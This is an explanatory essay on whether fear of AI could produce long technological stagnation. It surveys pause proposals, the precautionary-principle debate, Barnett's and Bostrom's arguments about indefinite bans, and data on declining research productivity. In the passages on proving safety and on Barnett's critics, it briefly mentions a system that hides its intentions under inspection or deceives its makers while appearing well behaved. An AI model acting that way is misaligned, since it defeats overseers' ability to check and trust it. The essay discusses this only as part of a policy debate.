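# Could fear of AI lead to long stagnation? The argument, the historical cases and the scenarios

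## What stagnation through fear of AI would mean

Stagnation through fear of artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical future in which people restrict AI out of fear, so tightly or for so long that advanced AI arrives decades late or never, while society is in long stagnation. Advanced AI means systems that match or exceed people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence means systems far beyond the best people in nearly all of it. Long stagnation means that a society's scientific and technical capabilities hardly advance for decades or more, and in the extreme case permanently.

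That description contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that fear could stop AI, and the second is that stopping AI would stop most other progress as well. A country that outlawed advanced AI could keep improving its vaccines, reactors and rockets. A ban would lead to stagnation only if the remaining problems were too hard for people to solve without AI, or if the restrictions spread to related fields such as computer hardware.

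### Four ways for AI to slow down

A technology can also stagnate because it disappoints people rather than because they fear it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had delivered little of what its researchers had promised, and public funding for the field ended at most British universities. Fear had little to do with it. Such a slump can look like restraint, since there are fewer new systems and less investment, but changing the law would not end it because the technology itself has to improve.

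A pause is a halt to some part of AI development that its backers intend to be temporary, ending either on a set date or once developers meet a condition such as passing a safety test. An essay by Scott Alexander on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2023) recounts a debate on pausing AI among forecasters, activists and people concerned with the long-term future. All of them thought AI dangerous, but they disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether anyone could bring one about, and whether it would help. They did roughly agree that the target would be new frontier models, which governments would forbid. These are the most capable models of their time, which in 2023 meant any model trained with more computing power than OpenAI's GPT-4.

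An indefinite pause has no fixed end date, whether or not anyone wants it to be permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) defines it as legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with laissez-faire, with no predictable expiry. Past moratoriums have differed in how long they lasted. Biologists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA (splicing genes from one organism into another), whereas the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963.

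Under a de facto ban, the activity stays legal, but the rules make it so expensive or so slow to approve that almost nobody does it. Barnett compares this to American nuclear power. Companies can legally build new plants, but national capacity has stayed roughly flat since 1990, partly, he argues, because regulators can keep tightening the rules without any obvious limit. Because no legislature votes for a de facto ban, nobody has to defend it, and opponents have no single law to repeal.

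A pause, an indefinite pause or a de facto ban counts as fear-driven restraint when people adopt it mainly because they fear what the technology may do. The motives are usually mixed. Barnett expects that people afraid for their jobs, or merely attached to the status quo, could take over a pause that others started for safety reasons.

### Why permanent stagnation can count as a catastrophe

Most of the vocabulary here comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. His paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. An existential catastrophe is an event that does either of these things. Bostrom describes four types of catastrophe.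 In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly achieve. In the other three, humanity dies out before reaching maturity, reaches it in a form that is irredeemably bad, or reaches it in good order and then ruins its prospects.

Bostrom described several ways humanity could stagnate, including a collapse with no recovery and an endless cycle of collapse and rebuilding. A lasting ban on AI would look more like a third, a plateau, where progress levels off somewhat above the present and stays there. People could be healthy, free and well fed for a million years and this would still count as stagnation, because Bostrom measures the loss against what humanity could have become.

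Whether stagnation would be an existential catastrophe depends on whether it is permanent. In a 2023 UnHerd interview with Florence Read, Bostrom said that a catastrophe has to have "some sort of indefinite longevity" to count as existential, and that even the total collapse of present civilisation might not count if another arose centuries later. By that standard, a thirty-year ban on AI is a delay. Barnett cites an essay from two decades earlier in which Bostrom concluded, within a utilitarian framework, that a delay of more than ten million years could be worth accepting if it cut existential risk by a single percentage point. So even a very long delay may be acceptable, while a permanent one would be a disaster, and people living under the ban would have no sure way to tell which they were in.

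Barnett does not accept the arithmetic because it rests on the assumptions that people now alive are replaceable and that a civilisation of two galaxies is twice as good as a civilisation of one. If existing people are given real weight, a few decades of stagnation is a serious harm even if progress later resumes, because the cures and wealth would come too late for them.

Others doubt that stagnation belongs in the same category as extinction. *Existential risk is badly named and leads to narrow focus*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates "extinction risks" from "stagnation risks" because preventing extinction is a priority under most ethical views, while the priority of preventing stagnation depends more on which view one holds. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, call Bostrom's definitions techno-utopian. In their view, the approach assumes that failing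 to realise an enormous future potential is a catastrophe, and that the duty to avoid it is overwhelming enough to justify exceptional actions. A reader who doesn't share that vision of the future might consider a stable world without superintelligence a perfectly good outcome.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the possible definitions and finds the notion still unclear. One of her distinctions matters a lot for whether a ban on AI could qualify. A catastrophe could be a loss of potential, meaning the best futures are no longer reachable, or a loss of expected value, meaning they have become much less likely. Hardly any ban would qualify under the first definition, because a later parliament can always repeal a law. Under the second, a ban could qualify while repeal was still possible, if repeal was improbable enough or some other disaster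 was likely to come first.

### The precautionary principle and the charge that it forbids itself

People who want to restrict AI before it has done great harm often appeal, by name or not, to the precautionary principle, the rule that serious possible harm can justify restriction before anyone has proved the harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates the rule with asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger to lungs because nobody had proved a causal link, and when the proof came it was often too late to prevent severe damage. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), traces the idea from German environmental policy in the 1970s to at least fourteen international documents, where its meaning varies.

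The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak form of the precautionary principle. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This form is weak because it doesn't require anyone to act and applies only to cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Statement, issued by a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists after a 1998 meeting in Wisconsin, is stronger. It drops the condition that the damage be serious or irreversible, says that precautionary measures *should* follow a threat of harm, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

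Sunstein criticises an even stronger rule, under which any possible danger to people or to nature obliges the government to regulate, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He objects that the rule "leads in no direction at all", because it forbids any course of action that carries a possible serious risk. Doing nothing carries such a risk, but so does restriction, which can take away benefits that would have saved lives or push people towards substitutes with dangers of their own. The rule therefore forbids both.

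In Sunstein's examples, strict testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them. A ban on nuclear power probably means burning more fossil fuel, and a ban on genetically modified crops may deprive poor countries of cheaper and healthier food. Sunstein thinks that when people find clear guidance in the principle in such cases, it is because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, focus on dangers that come easily to mind, and tend to believe that nature is benign and new technology is not.

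Applied to AI, the strong rule forbids developers to build a superintelligence, because they cannot show that it would be safe. It also forbids a ban, because nobody can show that a century without superintelligence would be safe. The world might, for example, suffer a pandemic that AI would have helped to stop. This is a problem for both sides. Someone who argues that governments must not slow AI down because stagnation might be catastrophic is relying on the same strong rule.

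Defenders of precaution have two replies. The more common one is that weaker forms escape the objection. Precautionary rules vary in how grave the harm must be, how much evidence of it they require, and how drastic the response is. At the extreme on all three, a rule does forbid the precautions it requires. A moderate rule usually doesn't, because the side effects of a modest precaution tend to fall short of the threshold that triggered it. Sunstein grants this. He finds the weak versions sensible, if close to truisms, and useful against lobbyists who demand certainty before any regulation. A weak rule would let a government act on suggestive evidence about AI while taking the harms of delay into account, but it would not specify how much delay is too much.

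Noah Sachs, another legal scholar, makes a bolder reply in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), arguing that Sunstein attacks a caricature of the principle. In Sachs's version, regulation is the default when a product poses a *serious* threat, and the producer can overcome that default by showing that the risk is acceptable, without having to prove that it is zero. The legislature decides what the producer must show, which might be that the product poses no substantial risk or simply that its benefits outweigh its harms. Sachs points out that American law already works this way for new drugs, pesticides, hazardous waste sites and nuclear plants. He answers the charge that the principle leads to paralysis with the example of medical licensing, which keeps untrained people from performing surgery but also leaves some places short of doctors. Legislatures have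 managed to choose even though lives are at stake either way.

That seems right but incomplete, because in Sachs's examples the applicant can usually meet the standard. A drug company, for instance, can run a trial. Barnett doubts that anyone could *prove* an AI system safe within decades, because the main worry is a system that hides its intentions even under close inspection. If he is correct, a licensing law that requires such proof is a de facto ban. When it passes, it could still look nearly identical to ordinary regulation, which requires something developers can demonstrate.

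### From Erewhon to the "permafrost"

The idea of a society giving up its machines out of fear is much older than the computer. In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country where, centuries earlier, a professor had convinced his readers that machines were evolving and would one day supplant the human race. After a long civil war, the anti-machine party destroyed every mechanical invention of the previous 271 years, a cutoff reached by haggling, and outlawed new ones. Another Erewhonian writer had argued that machines were extra limbs, and so a part of humanity rather than a rival to it. The book is a satire written with Darwin's theory in mind and shouldn't be read as a forecast, but it does describe the whole sequence in which a persuasive argument about a future danger leads to a general ban and then to centuries of stagnation.

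Bill Joy meant it seriously. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired* in April 2000, he argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were unlike earlier dangerous technologies. Their products might copy themselves, and small groups could use them without the scarce materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons require. His remedy was relinquishment: people should stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous, and to that end should limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Joy set no end date. (The physicist Max Tegmark later put futures without superintelligence, some of them achieved by giving technology up, among the scenarios in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*.)

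In 2023 Bostrom, who had spent years warning about AI, told Read in an interview that it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI. He said he had begun to fear that society might "overshoot" and end in a "permafrost", with AI so stigmatised that nobody could say anything good about it. He thought this unlikely, though less so than a year before. Some commentators said he had recanted. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* (2023), calls that reading highly misleading. The interview supports Mowshowitz, since Bostrom also said that AI was more dangerous than most people realised and that the right level of concern was slightly higher than the current one.

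In the responses that Mowshowitz collects, people worried about AI agree with Bostrom to a striking extent. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its pessimism about AI, wrote that never building AI would lose nearly all of the future's value. He called the risk of too much caution real, but far smaller than the risk of too little. Their disagreement with Bostrom is mainly about three questions.

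Mowshowitz puts the chance that humanity never builds AI with human-level general ability above 1 per cent, and below 10 per cent if the technology is not too difficult and civilisation holds together for a few decades. Barnett's estimate is between 10 and 50 per cent, but it covers any open-ended restriction that causes a delay of more than ten years, so the two estimates hardly conflict.

How bad stagnation would be depends on whether it ends, how much weight people alive today should get, and whether levelling off at a comfortable standard of living is a loss at all.

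Mowshowitz is unusually willing to put numbers on how stagnation compares with the danger of going too fast. He would accept some risk that building such AI kills everyone rather than have humanity never build it. The most he would accept is more than 2 per cent, but far less than 50 per cent and far less than he thinks the risk actually is.

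## The case that fear could stop AI for good

Permanent stagnation could happen without anyone wanting it. People who take the possibility seriously describe a series of fairly ordinary decisions. As AI becomes more capable, more people fear it, and governments restrict it. Something then keeps the restrictions in place after the original reason for them has gone, and no country outside them builds advanced AI. Eventually a world without it seems normal, and nobody in power has much reason to reopen the question. The stagnation is permanent only if every step happens. If the restrictions lapse after eight years, or a rival state ignores them, advanced AI is only delayed.

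### How the restrictions could start

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett puts the chance of such a pause at 10 to 50 per cent. That estimate covers only part of this chain, because an indefinite pause in his sense needn't last for ever. He defines advanced AI as AI that can automate nearly all human intellectual labour, at a running cost of less than $25 for the equivalent of an hour's thought. Under that definition, a world full of useful but weaker or more expensive AI would still count as paused.

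He sees three routes to such a pause. Governments could ban advanced AI because people fear it broadly, as they fear human cloning. They could announce a temporary halt and keep extending it, much as Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 became part of a permanent phase-out. Or they could tighten the rules until they amount to a ban. The extended halt would be the easiest for voters and politicians to accept, because they would never have to vote to give up AI.

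Writing in 2023, when the demand for restrictions was new, Barnett recalled that before 2022 few of the people who worried about AI risk were asking for strict rules right away. A year or so later, such calls were common. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, wanted an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs. The main things that had changed were AI's abilities and the attention it received, so Barnett inferred that further progress would bring more and stronger demands for restrictions.

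Three years later, that looks about half right. The demands have spread. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow how fast they improve their models. At a panel described by Constantin (2026) in *DealBook AGI panel*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause in training frontier models. But Amodei's proposal is milder than Yudkowsky's was, because he wants only a slower pace and expects progress to still seem fast.

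Even the strictest campaigners don't quite ask for AI to stop forever. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a global ban under a treaty of unlimited duration. But Bostrom observes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they still seem to want superintelligence built eventually, after a very long delay and perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. So if AI stops for good, it will probably be because a pause lasted longer than the people who asked for it intended.

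### What could keep a pause going

A pause can have an end condition that nobody can meet, such as proof of safety. Barnett thinks that proof could be decades away unless there is a breakthrough in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Without a breakthrough, more of the same testing doesn't help much, and an official who approves a release will get the blame if it goes wrong.

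Legislators could choose a better condition. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, interviews a researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI and has now joined its board. Christiano wants the laboratories to pause further progress on algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Inspectors can at least check locks, networks and staff. (Security against a determined state has no obvious finishing line either, so a nervous regulator could keep raising this bar too.)

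One critic commenting on Barnett's essay suggested that regulators could end a pause piecemeal, allowing particular kinds of AI as experts learned to use them safely. Barnett replied that a moratorium, as people usually understand the word, means not building the technology at all until the moratorium ends. He did not object to lasting rules against dangerous systems, if anyone knew how to write them. Much of the danger he describes therefore depends on how the rules for a pause are written.

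A pause can also look more dangerous to end the longer it lasts. If a law forbids large training runs while chips and algorithms keep improving, unused capability builds up, which is called an overhang. Barnett notes that the price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945. At that rate, a developer who waited ten years could buy between ten and thirty times as much computation for the same money, before counting any better algorithms. When the law lapsed, developers could jump straight to systems far more capable than any yet tested. Officials would foresee this and hesitate to end the pause, and the overhang would keep growing in the meantime. Barnett thinks they might repeatedly double down on the restrictions, or lift them only very slowly.

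*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, raises an almost opposite worry. It argues that humanity should take the risk of building superintelligence now. It claims that AI progress is driven only by Moore's law, the long-run improvement in chips, and by growing investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. In this account, a pause would break that momentum, investors would leave, and an AI winter would follow. Restarting would then be hard even if it were legally allowed.

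The overhang argument and the investment argument are in tension. If investment collapses, so does much of the demand for better chips, and the overhang grows slowly. If the overhang grows quickly, somebody must still be paying for progress, and would presumably pay for a training run as soon as it was legal. Either argument could hold for a particular pause, but a case that relies on both at full strength is overstated. The investment argument also explains a slump better than a permanent stop. In wolajacy's own account, Moore's law continues, and investors have returned to AI after earlier winters.

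Barnett also worries that other groups could hijack the pause. People who wanted it for safety would accept ending it once the safety problem was solved, but workers who feared for their jobs would not, since a perfectly safe system could still replace them. Each group that joins the coalition adds its own reason to continue, so the pause ends only when every powerful group is satisfied. The argument is fairly persuasive. One commenter who doubted that short pauses turn into long ones accepted it, and added that people lobbying to protect jobs could easily become far more influential than those worried about safety.

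The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued that moral stigma could slow AI more than law would, and he welcomes this. Stigma needs no legislature or inspectors. It works when graduates refuse jobs at AI companies, funds refuse to invest in them, and politicians avoid defending them in public. Bostrom dreaded the same condition, which he called a "permafrost" in 2023.

Any parliament can repeal a ban on AI, but a strong enough stigma could make the ban permanent, because nobody would propose repealing it. AI may not attract such a stigma, though. Human cloning is easy to shun because almost nobody has ever used it or wanted to, whereas people already use AI at work and at home. They might come to abhor superintelligence and still use chatbots, but only if they saw a clear line between the two.

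### Postponement without end

Bostrom's 2026 paper adds a mechanism that doesn't depend on hostility to AI. People often discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future, a habit known as hyperbolic discounting. His example is a swimmer who decides to go in and then hesitates at the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be around 50 per cent per minute to explain that hesitation, which would be absurd for other decisions.

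A committee deciding when to launch a superintelligence might sincerely agree to launch in ten years. At that distance, the danger feels as remote as the benefits. When the day arrives, the danger is immediate but most of the benefits are still in the future, so the committee sets a later date. Nothing prevents it from postponing again when that date comes.

The postponement can repeat even if every member of the committee is perfectly consistent. Bostrom supposes that the people with influence are always neither very old nor very sick. Such people can afford to wait a few decades for a safer launch, and it's in their interest to do so. By the time those decades have passed, a new cohort has replaced them, with decades of its own to spare. The old and the ill, who have the most to gain from an early launch, never get to decide. (Real governments fit this less well than one might expect, since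 plenty of national leaders are in their seventies.)

Bostrom says this could "theoretically" happen, but he thinks competition among several actors would probably prevent it. He worries more about a world with one dominant actor, or an international body with wide discretion over when to launch, because nobody else would launch while that actor or body hesitated.

### Who is able to end each kind of pause

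The same thought explains how he ranks pauses. He most favors one in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions once advanced AI becomes possible. Such a pause needs no regulator or treaty, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. If the case for caution is very clear, the competitor might agree to stop too, but others will catch up sooner or later. However, there may be hardly any lead to use. Bostrom puts the current one at a few months and says it's unclear who holds it.

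A government moratorium can last longer, because rivals at home can't end it by catching up. Bostrom thinks how long it lasts depends on how it came about. Officials who adopt it as a technical measure can later drop it in the same way. If it follows a broad political mobilisation against AI that has stigmatised the idea of superintelligence, it is more likely to last too long or become permanent. He thinks a law that permits advanced AI once it meets safety standards would be better in theory, but that in practice it might be hard to write sensible criteria precisely enough. This is similar to Barnett's worry about proof.

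Bostrom thinks an international prohibition carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, and that the better it works, the greater the risk. Under a tightly enforced global ban, development could not continue anywhere, so no one's progress could force the others to reconsider. A loosely enforced ban probably won't become permanent, but the work will go on in covert programmes and in the states least willing to cooperate. He sees more promise in a limited pause. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced and close to building dangerous systems, the two governments might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest computing centres were idle.

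As a pause widens from a company to a country to the whole world, fewer outsiders remain who could end it. This is the strongest part of the case because it doesn't depend on guessing the public mood decades from now. It also creates a tradeoff between making a pause safe and making it temporary, because the outsiders who could end it could also develop AI while it lasts.

Bostrom thinks a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire in fourteen ways, and permanence is only one of them. Several of the others would lead to *less* restraint. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have been useful. If campaigners go unheeded and no catastrophe follows, people will take the next warning less seriously. A push for a pause might also lead AI companies to close ranks and marginalise safety researchers, or alert governments to the strategic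 value of AI and so intensify the race. Others would make stagnation worse if it came. A pause could cause a recession and general pessimism, with people fighting over what they see as a fixed stock of resources.

Bostrom is open to pausing. His slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means that developers should move quickly to the point where advanced AI is possible, then be ready to wait before deploying it fully. Researchers learn most about a system's safety when they have the actual system to study, so a short pause at that stage should improve safety more than an equally long pause earlier. In a November 2026 interview, he favoured having the ability to pause and called a permanent halt far-fetched but potentially catastrophic.

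A pause might have lasting effects even after it ended. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, has warned that premature rules could lock in a poor political order. Barnett makes a related point about Germany, where East and West had similar political cultures before the division, yet decades after reunification East Germans were still substantially more likely to vote for socialist politicians. He thinks a harsh regime for suppressing AI could shape a society's attitudes in the same way. If the regime lasted for centuries, people might come to regard technological stasis as natural and desirable. Nobody would then need to enforce the ban, although some other disaster might eventually end the civilisation. Barnett doesn't find this last scenario particularly plausible.

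### The weakest link

The weakest step in the argument is the requirement that every capable country hold back at once. Without a world government, Barnett expects work on frontier AI to continue even if individual nations try to pause, because a country that defects could become richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. Sustaining a ban for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state. Constantin reports that the entrepreneur Max Hodak gave Hendrycks a similar answer on the DealBook panel, saying that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state".

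The overhang weakens this link further. As computation gets cheaper and algorithms improve, lifting a ban becomes more frightening, which gives officials more reason to extend it, but more people also become able to break it. A long ban would presumably need ever stricter enforcement to remain equally effective.

One of Barnett's critics argued that capable AI would spread to the most permissive places until governments felt they had to lift the pause to keep up. Another thought that people and states would almost certainly drop a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule to preserve it. Barnett replied to the first that he had never called it "very likely" that a short pause would become indefinite, only "somewhat plausible". To the second he replied that about a quarter of humanity already lives under closed autocracies, and that totalitarian states were enormously influential in the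 last century. These examples show that such governments are possible, but not that rival governments would merge, or trust one another, to stop a technology that each of them wants.

Barnett gives no calculation for his estimate of 10 to 50 per cent. His historical evidence is a short list of moratoriums. Those on recombinant DNA, some genetic screening (2013) and gain-of-function research (2014), which covers experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, soon ended. Those on above-ground nuclear tests, human cloning and editing the human germline became bans. The list shows that both outcomes happen, but not how often, because Barnett chose the cases without giving a rule for choosing them.

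The bans that lasted also differ from a ban on AI in how much countries had to give up. A country that refuses to clone people gives up very little wealth or power, and the nuclear powers that stopped testing above ground could still test below it. By Barnett's account, a country that gave up advanced AI would give up more than any country has ever gained from a technology. His list doesn't include a lasting worldwide ban on something hugely profitable and militarily decisive, which would be a better comparison.

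His estimate also combines the chance that governments severely restrict advanced AI with the chance that the restriction then lasts, and he doesn't separate the two. If, for illustration, severe restriction has a 50 per cent chance, an overall figure of 10 per cent would mean that one in five such restrictions lasted more than ten years without a fixed end. An overall figure of 50 per cent would mean that all of them did, which is hard to reconcile with his own list, where half of the moratoriums ended quickly.

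The estimate does rest on more than analogy, though. The arguments about proof, overhang and hijacking give reasons why an AI pause in particular would be hard to end, and they don't depend on the precedent of cloning bans. They support a delay of ten or twenty years, which a few leading countries might produce by acting in parallel, since not many can build frontier models. A figure towards the lower end of Barnett's range seems defensible for such a delay. A permanent halt would need worldwide enforcement, or a stigma that every great power shares for generations, so it must be much less likely.

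### Whether people will do too little or too much

Bensinger, who wants a long pause, replies that underreaction is more likely than overreaction and would do more harm. He thinks nobody has much idea how to make smarter-than-human systems reliable or safe, and that once such systems exist there will be very little time to find out before they spread. A society that restricts AI too much can change its mind later, which it can't do if it restricts AI too little and everyone dies.

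Bensinger's asymmetry between overreacting and underreacting holds as long as the overreaction can be undone. It weakens if a halt might become permanent, because then both mistakes are final, though humanity would at least survive an overreaction. The comparison therefore depends on whether a halt could become permanent, which is the hardest step in the argument to believe. Someone who expects competition to break any pause within a few decades should find the asymmetry convincing, at least over the long term. It is less convincing for someone who cares mainly about people alive today, many of whom would die before the pause ended.

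Bensinger's point about likelihood is harder to settle because he and Barnett expect different things from society. Barnett thinks most people are wary of new technology. He expects every relevant nation to regulate AI, and public concern about its risks to grow until it exceeds concern about climate change and inflation. This makes him both optimistic about AI and nervous about pauses. If societies are that cautious, they will probably catch the worst dangers without a ban, but they may also restrict AI too much. If they are as careless as Bensinger fears, excessive restriction is much less likely and AI is much more dangerous.

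They also disagree about AI itself. Barnett pointed to GPT-4, which seemed to understand and act on most nuances of human morality, and argued that developers would probably succeed in training later systems to be kind. One of his critics replied that a system intelligent enough to deceive its makers would look just as well behaved. Barnett accepted that a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he wanted strong evidence before anyone pushed for such a state. In 2023 he thought the arguments for catastrophe were too abstract to provide that evidence.

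## The case that civilisation needs AI to manage itself

The harm from a ban on AI would depend on how well people could manage without it. Some writers doubt they could manage for long, because a technological civilisation keeps producing problems harder than the ones it has just solved. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that not developing advanced AI would be a serious moral failure, with a loss on the scale of extinction. In one of its scenarios, humanity never builds advanced AI because it fears the risk.

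The argument goes like this:

1. Technology makes a society's problems more complex.
2. People's unaided ability to solve problems grows more slowly than the problems do.
3. The gap between the two raises the chance of disaster.
4. AI can close the gap.
5. So a civilisation that restricts AI stays in danger.

The premises come from different writers, most of whom weren't thinking about AI bans and some of whom had other remedies in mind. The conclusion also needs an unlisted premise, that only AI could close the gap. There is much less evidence for this than for the claim that AI would help, though the two are easy to confuse.

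### Whether problems outgrow the people solving them

The engineer Douglas Engelbart wrote in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) that population and output were rising quickly, but that people's problems were growing more complex even faster, and becoming more urgent. He offered no measurements for this claim, which was his reason for a research programme on cognitive tools, meaning anything that extends people's ability to understand, forecast, decide or coordinate. He imagined an architect designing a building on a three-foot screen. A computer "clerk" redraws the hillside as the architect plans the excavation, and calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

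Engelbart's work often supports the first premise but fits awkwardly with the second. He thought intelligence was unlikely to be what limited anyone's effectiveness. People tackle complex problems through artefacts, language, methods and training, and he expected improvements in these to bring gains comparable to those in travel since the days of the horse and the sailing boat. If that is right, nobody's ability is ever really "unaided". The argument depends on how far people could get with every tool except advanced AI.

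*Excerpts from the Collapse of Complex Societies*, taken from the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's 1988 book, explains why solving problems might get more expensive. Societies respond to trouble by adding officials, specialists, soldiers and training. They try the cheapest solutions first, so each new layer costs more and achieves less. Eventually a society spends its reserves on running costs and has nothing left for a shock. Rome survived military disasters in its war with Hannibal, but the defeat at Hadrianople in 378 AD weakened it badly, even though the losses were smaller relative to the empire's size and wealth.

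Tainter's theory is about the resources societies need to solve problems, though, so a society that finds a new source of energy or wealth can escape diminishing returns for a time. The Niskanen Center's *The Possible Relevance of Joseph Tainter* notes that premodern states could get new wealth mainly by conquest and plunder, and asks whether the model still applies. Tainter thinks it does. In *Sustainability of Complex Societies* (1995), he expected diminishing returns to limit how modern societies deal with global change, and he recommended historical understanding and more energy. AI might have the same effect as a new source of energy if it greatly reduced the resources needed to solve problems, but this extends his theory beyond what he found in the Roman and Mayan record.

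The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon called the shortfall an "ingenuity gap", a term he used in a journal article before he made it the title of a book in 2000. A summary of one of his talks by the Carnegie Endowment (2000) defines ingenuity as ideas applied to solve problems, whether technical or social. The gap appears when the amount of ingenuity a society needs to keep up its standard of living grows faster than the supply. Homer-Dixon listed five things that limit the supply:

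- the human brain struggles to analyse complex systems;
- markets misprice things, especially in the natural environment;
- nature puts physical obstacles in the way of science, as with nuclear fusion;
- special interests use new communications to block legislation;
- events move too fast for democracies to build a consensus.

More intelligence would help most directly with the brain's limits and perhaps with the obstacles in science, but it wouldn't make a lobby give up. In an interview with *READ* magazine, reprinted in Penguin Random House's *Author Q&A*, Homer-Dixon said that the ideas behind good institutions ultimately matter more than those behind new technologies, because a society needs working institutions before it can get the technology. So he gives rather limited support to a technical remedy.

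### How quickly research is getting harder

The best numbers for the second premise come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which treats economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. A fixed number of researchers could sustain steady growth if their productivity stayed constant, but the paper found that American research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, while research effort had risen 23-fold. Research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often just to keep growing at the same rate.

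Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in narrower fields. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, a figure they kept in the version published in 2020. Research productivity in developing new drugs fell by 3.5 per cent a year between 1970 and 2015. For corn yields, it fell by 6 to 10 per cent a year, depending on which research they counted. But on one measure, cotton research became slightly more productive, and some cancer research improved for a decade before it declined.

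Patents show something similar. Lael Gilbert reports in *The End of Invention?* that Tainter and his colleagues examined three million patents and found that research teams had grown dramatically since the mid-1970s, while the number of patents per inventor had dropped.

These figures measure something narrower than the title suggests. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, so a field that improved by the same absolute amount each year would show falling research productivity. They concede that a more accurate title might be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Productivity in the economy is also weak evidence of whether a government can contain a pandemic.

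*Draft for comment*, an essay on the same research, accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that this alone doesn't imply stagnation. Growth continued through the twentieth century because research effort kept rising. The trouble would start if effort stopped rising, and one of the models that Bloom and colleagues discuss makes it possible to estimate how much:

growth rate = α × S ÷ A^β

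Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort, α is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For the American economy they estimate β at 3.4, with productivity growth of about 1.5 per cent a year. On those figures, if research effort stayed flat, growth would halve in about twenty years and fall to a quarter of one per cent a year after a century. Productivity would rise by around 70 per cent over the century, whereas at the old rate it would more than quadruple.

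That is close to long stagnation, although progress never quite stops. AI could matter most in this situation, because a system that can do research adds to research effort without anyone having to raise and educate more scientists.

### A plateau that is dangerous every year

The argument depends on slow growth being dangerous, not just disappointing. The philosopher William MacAskill gave the reason in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). A society might stagnate after it has invented terrible weapons but before it has good defences against them. It would then face some chance of catastrophe every year, and the total risk would grow the longer it stagnated.

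*My take on What We Owe the Future* (elifland, 2022) quotes MacAskill's estimate of a 35 per cent chance of stagnation this century. MacAskill also argued that its expected length was over a thousand years, because even if there was a 90 per cent chance that it would last only a couple of centuries, the other 10 per cent might mean ten thousand years.

That average can make the plateau sound much more dangerous than it is, though the danger is still great. As an illustration, suppose the background risk, meaning the risk of existential catastrophe from everything other than the launch of advanced AI, is one in a thousand per year. Two centuries at that level carry a risk of about 18 per cent, and ten thousand years make catastrophe almost certain. With MacAskill's odds, the overall risk is about 26 per cent. Using the average length instead would give nearly 70 per cent.

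elifland thinks MacAskill greatly overestimates stagnation. elifland's own figure is 5 per cent, with an expected length of 600 years, and a group of five forecasters that included elifland also arrived at 5 per cent. Some of the disagreement is about measurement. Internet services may have made researchers more productive in ways that economic statistics hardly capture, and a new paradigm can bring a fresh supply of easy discoveries, as deep learning did.

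Much of it, however, is about AI. elifland gave an 80 per cent chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe, which leaves at most 20 per cent for stagnation. That limit does not apply if fear has stopped AI. For worlds without transformative AI, elifland still puts the chance of stagnation at 25 per cent, and calculates that MacAskill's figures imply about 52 per cent. Both use "stagnation" to mean slowing economic growth, which is milder than long stagnation. MacAskill has since turned to preparing for human-level AI, and told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he takes seriously the idea that it could arrive within a few years.

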